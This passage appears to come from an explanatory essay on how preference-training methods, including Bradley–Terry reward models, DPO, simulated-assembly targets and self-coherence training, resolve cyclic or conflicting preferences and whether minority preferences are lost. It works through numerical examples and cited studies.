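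The model's own earlier preferences did not affect the choice of ranking. People supplied the comparisons, random flips caused most of the conflicts, and the win–loss rule settled them. The rule can't distinguish a flipped label from a real difference in taste. If one annotator in ten had consistently preferred shorter summaries, REPAIR could have overruled that annotator's choices in the same way as the random errors.

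### Other ways to dispose of a cycle

Later methods handle the same conflict differently. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method that treats cycles in AI feedback as errors. It looks for the smallest set of judgments whose removal would break every cycle, much as Houtman and Maks discard the fewest choices, and trains the model on the rest. The model could therefore still learn a ranking from a cycle of three judgments. The filter in *ELSPR* (2025) instead turns such a cycle into three ties, because each option has won once. It keeps only training examples that agree with the result, so it would drop all three judgments and leave the model nothing to learn from the cycle.

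Developers have a practical reason to remove conflicting data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that two models did better on almost all benchmarks after the researchers dropped comparisons that conflicted with the scores of a separately trained model. Many of those comparisons were probably noise, since the labels often came from GPT-4 scoring replies of nearly equal quality. But benchmark results can't show whether a particular discarded comparison was a mistake or an unusual preference.

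Removing cycles is also a choice, because some models can learn them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an experiment with three replies, chosen so that each beat another on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, just as the three cars do on speed, safety and beauty. A fourth reply beat all three. A single ranking can get at most five of the six comparisons right. Preference models designed to represent cycles first learned that the fourth reply was best and then learned the cycle, although a version with too few dimensions failed.

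### The ordering inside ordinary preference training

Many developers impose a single ordering without intending to remove cycles. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a Bradley–Terry score that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model, like a utility function, can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if they are transitive, so if three labelers' rankings produce a cycle like Condorcet's, no reward model can represent it.

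Even without a cycle, this training can hide disagreement. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer reply A to reply B. The reward model can record this accurately, with a score gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting from its earlier behavior, and the best it can then do is

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

If the language model was equally likely to write either reply before retraining and the penalty weight is 0.1, the new odds are about 4,800 to 1 against B. The reward model still predicts that 30% of people prefer B, but the language model almost never writes it.

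Here training has in effect multiplied the score gap by ten. The same increase almost eliminated accidental cycles in the earlier agent, which had no conflict to resolve. If preference training changes a model's questionnaire answers in this way, a utility function will fit them far better, even though nobody has resolved the labelers' disagreement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that when the labels conflict, DPO increasingly favors the majority's replies, while the implied reward margins for the minority's choices stay negative and become more so. This is unavoidable for a pair on which the two groups disagree, because one group's margin is the negative of the other's.

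In both methods, the number of labelers on each side largely determines how the conflict is settled. The developer also influences the outcome by deciding whom to ask and how many comparisons to collect from each group.

### Training a model toward a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues used a target that keeps some of the disagreement. They wanted to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated by having Llama 3.3 70B play six citizens for each question. Each citizen had a profile drawn from US census data and a randomly assigned party, and voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares. If the vote was four to two, they trained it to choose the more popular outcome with a probability of 67%.

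They call this utility control, but they didn't fit a utility function to the votes before training on them. The votes could therefore contain cycles, especially because different simulated citizens answered each question. Six votes are also a noisy sample. If 60% of the simulated population favors an outcome, six randomly chosen members will give it a majority 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and favor the other outcome 18% of the time.

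The study trained the model on four-fifths of 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes and tested it on the rest. On the test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is good evidence that the model learned a pattern extending beyond the pairs it had seen. The increase doesn't show that the new preferences were more coherent than the old ones, since the majority's preferences can form a cycle, which a model could match perfectly.

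The score also doesn't measure whether the model preserves minority votes. After a four-to-two vote, a model counts as correct whether it picks the majority's outcome 67% of the time, which keeps the minority's share, or every time. The training target favors the 67% model, so this method can at least preserve minority preferences, unlike one that trains only on the winning outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues intended to change the preferences behind the model's behavior, not just its answers. But the training directly rewarded answers of "A" or "B" to the questionnaire, so evidence of a deeper change has to come from other results. They report that the model's political bias visibly fell. On the open questions, the model named the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. They describe this rate as mostly preserved.

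The figure fell by nearly a fifth, perhaps because the training made the model less likely to act on its utilities in general, or because its open answers still followed its old preferences on some questions. Scoring the new open answers against both the old and the new utilities would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers matched the old utilities better, the training would have replaced the model's preferences with the assembly's in the questionnaire but not in its open answers.

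### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can also let the model's own predictions settle the conflict. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that no person had supplied. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a few random labels and keeps adding or revising others. It looks for a set with a high score on

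α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. If the labels include both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", the algorithm tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one that scores highest. It checks comparisons only for this kind of contradiction, so a cycle through three replies could remain.

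Training on these labels worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels when the task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

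The method failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in its existing standard for poems favored mentioning the sun. The method can therefore bring out a standard the model already has, but it can't discover somebody else's unusual preference.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. By coherence they mean how probable a whole set of answers is according to a model, which is different from transitivity. They illustrate it with two questions about sauces. Rounding their tiny probabilities to zero, the model expects these combinations:

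| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mayo on fries** | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Ketchup on fries** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| **Another sauce on fries** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The most coherent pair of answers is mayo for both, at 30%. But mustard is more popular than mayo on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayo on fries, each by 35% to 30%. If the percentages stood for groups of people, this method would choose the largest group that agreed on both questions. That group would lose a vote on each question, and the other 70% of people wanted mayo on neither.

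A preference cycle can also be coherent in this sense. If a model picks the winner of each pairing in rock-paper-scissors, the most probable set of answers is a cycle. Optimizing for this kind of coherence removes a cycle only if the model assigns a higher probability to answers without one.

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers by repeatedly having the model answer a question again with its answers to other questions in the prompt. With a small Llama model, accuracy on 100 math problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The researchers changed only the prompts, so the model would answer as before without those answers in the prompt. To make the change last, they would have to train the model on the results.

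The model sometimes settled on a narrow set of answers that supported one another but were mostly wrong. Generating half of the new answers with the original prompt made this less common. In math, checking the answers against a key reveals the problem. Without a key for preferences, a model that settled on a few mutually supporting ones might look like a model that had resolved its conflicts well.

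Of these methods, self-consistency training gives the agent the largest role in choosing the resolution. Qiu and colleagues propose it as a model of reflection in people and AIs. But an outside program decides which answer to reconsider, and the model need not detect any conflict. The developer can also steer the outcome by choosing the model used to judge coherence. For example, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a model trained for safety so that deceptive answers count as less coherent.

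### Whether the losing preferences are gone

When training makes a model's choices fit a single ordering better, the preferences that lost out may have disappeared or may just no longer show in its usual answers. In the Moral Machine results from Chawla and colleagues, for example, Gemma 4 31B's single ordering had a correlation of 0.68 with the largest human ordering, which protects vulnerable people. Neither the human ordering that protects people of high status nor a smaller third one appeared in Gemma's choices.

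Chawla and colleagues count this as a success for alignment compared with the older Gemma 3 12B. It also means that orderings with 41% of the weight among people are missing from Gemma 4's answers. The comparison doesn't show that training removed them, because Gemma 4 may never have expressed them.

A developer with saved copies of the model from before and after preference training could test whether the old preference remains. If the earlier copy sometimes protected high-status people and the later one never does, the developer could prompt the later copy to answer as someone who favors high-status people. A good imitation would show that the model can still reproduce the ordering, but not that the ordering still influences its choices. To test for that influence, the developer could look for new situations in which the later copy protects high-status people without such a prompt.

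The developer could test whether the training target or the model determined the resolution by taking a model whose preferences among three options form a cycle and training identical copies of it, one on each of the six possible rankings. If every copy learns its ranking equally easily and keeps it equally well, the target determined the resolution. If the copies learn one ranking from fewer examples, or shift toward it during later unrelated training, the model already favored that ranking. The developer could then check whether it is the ranking fitted to the model's original choices.
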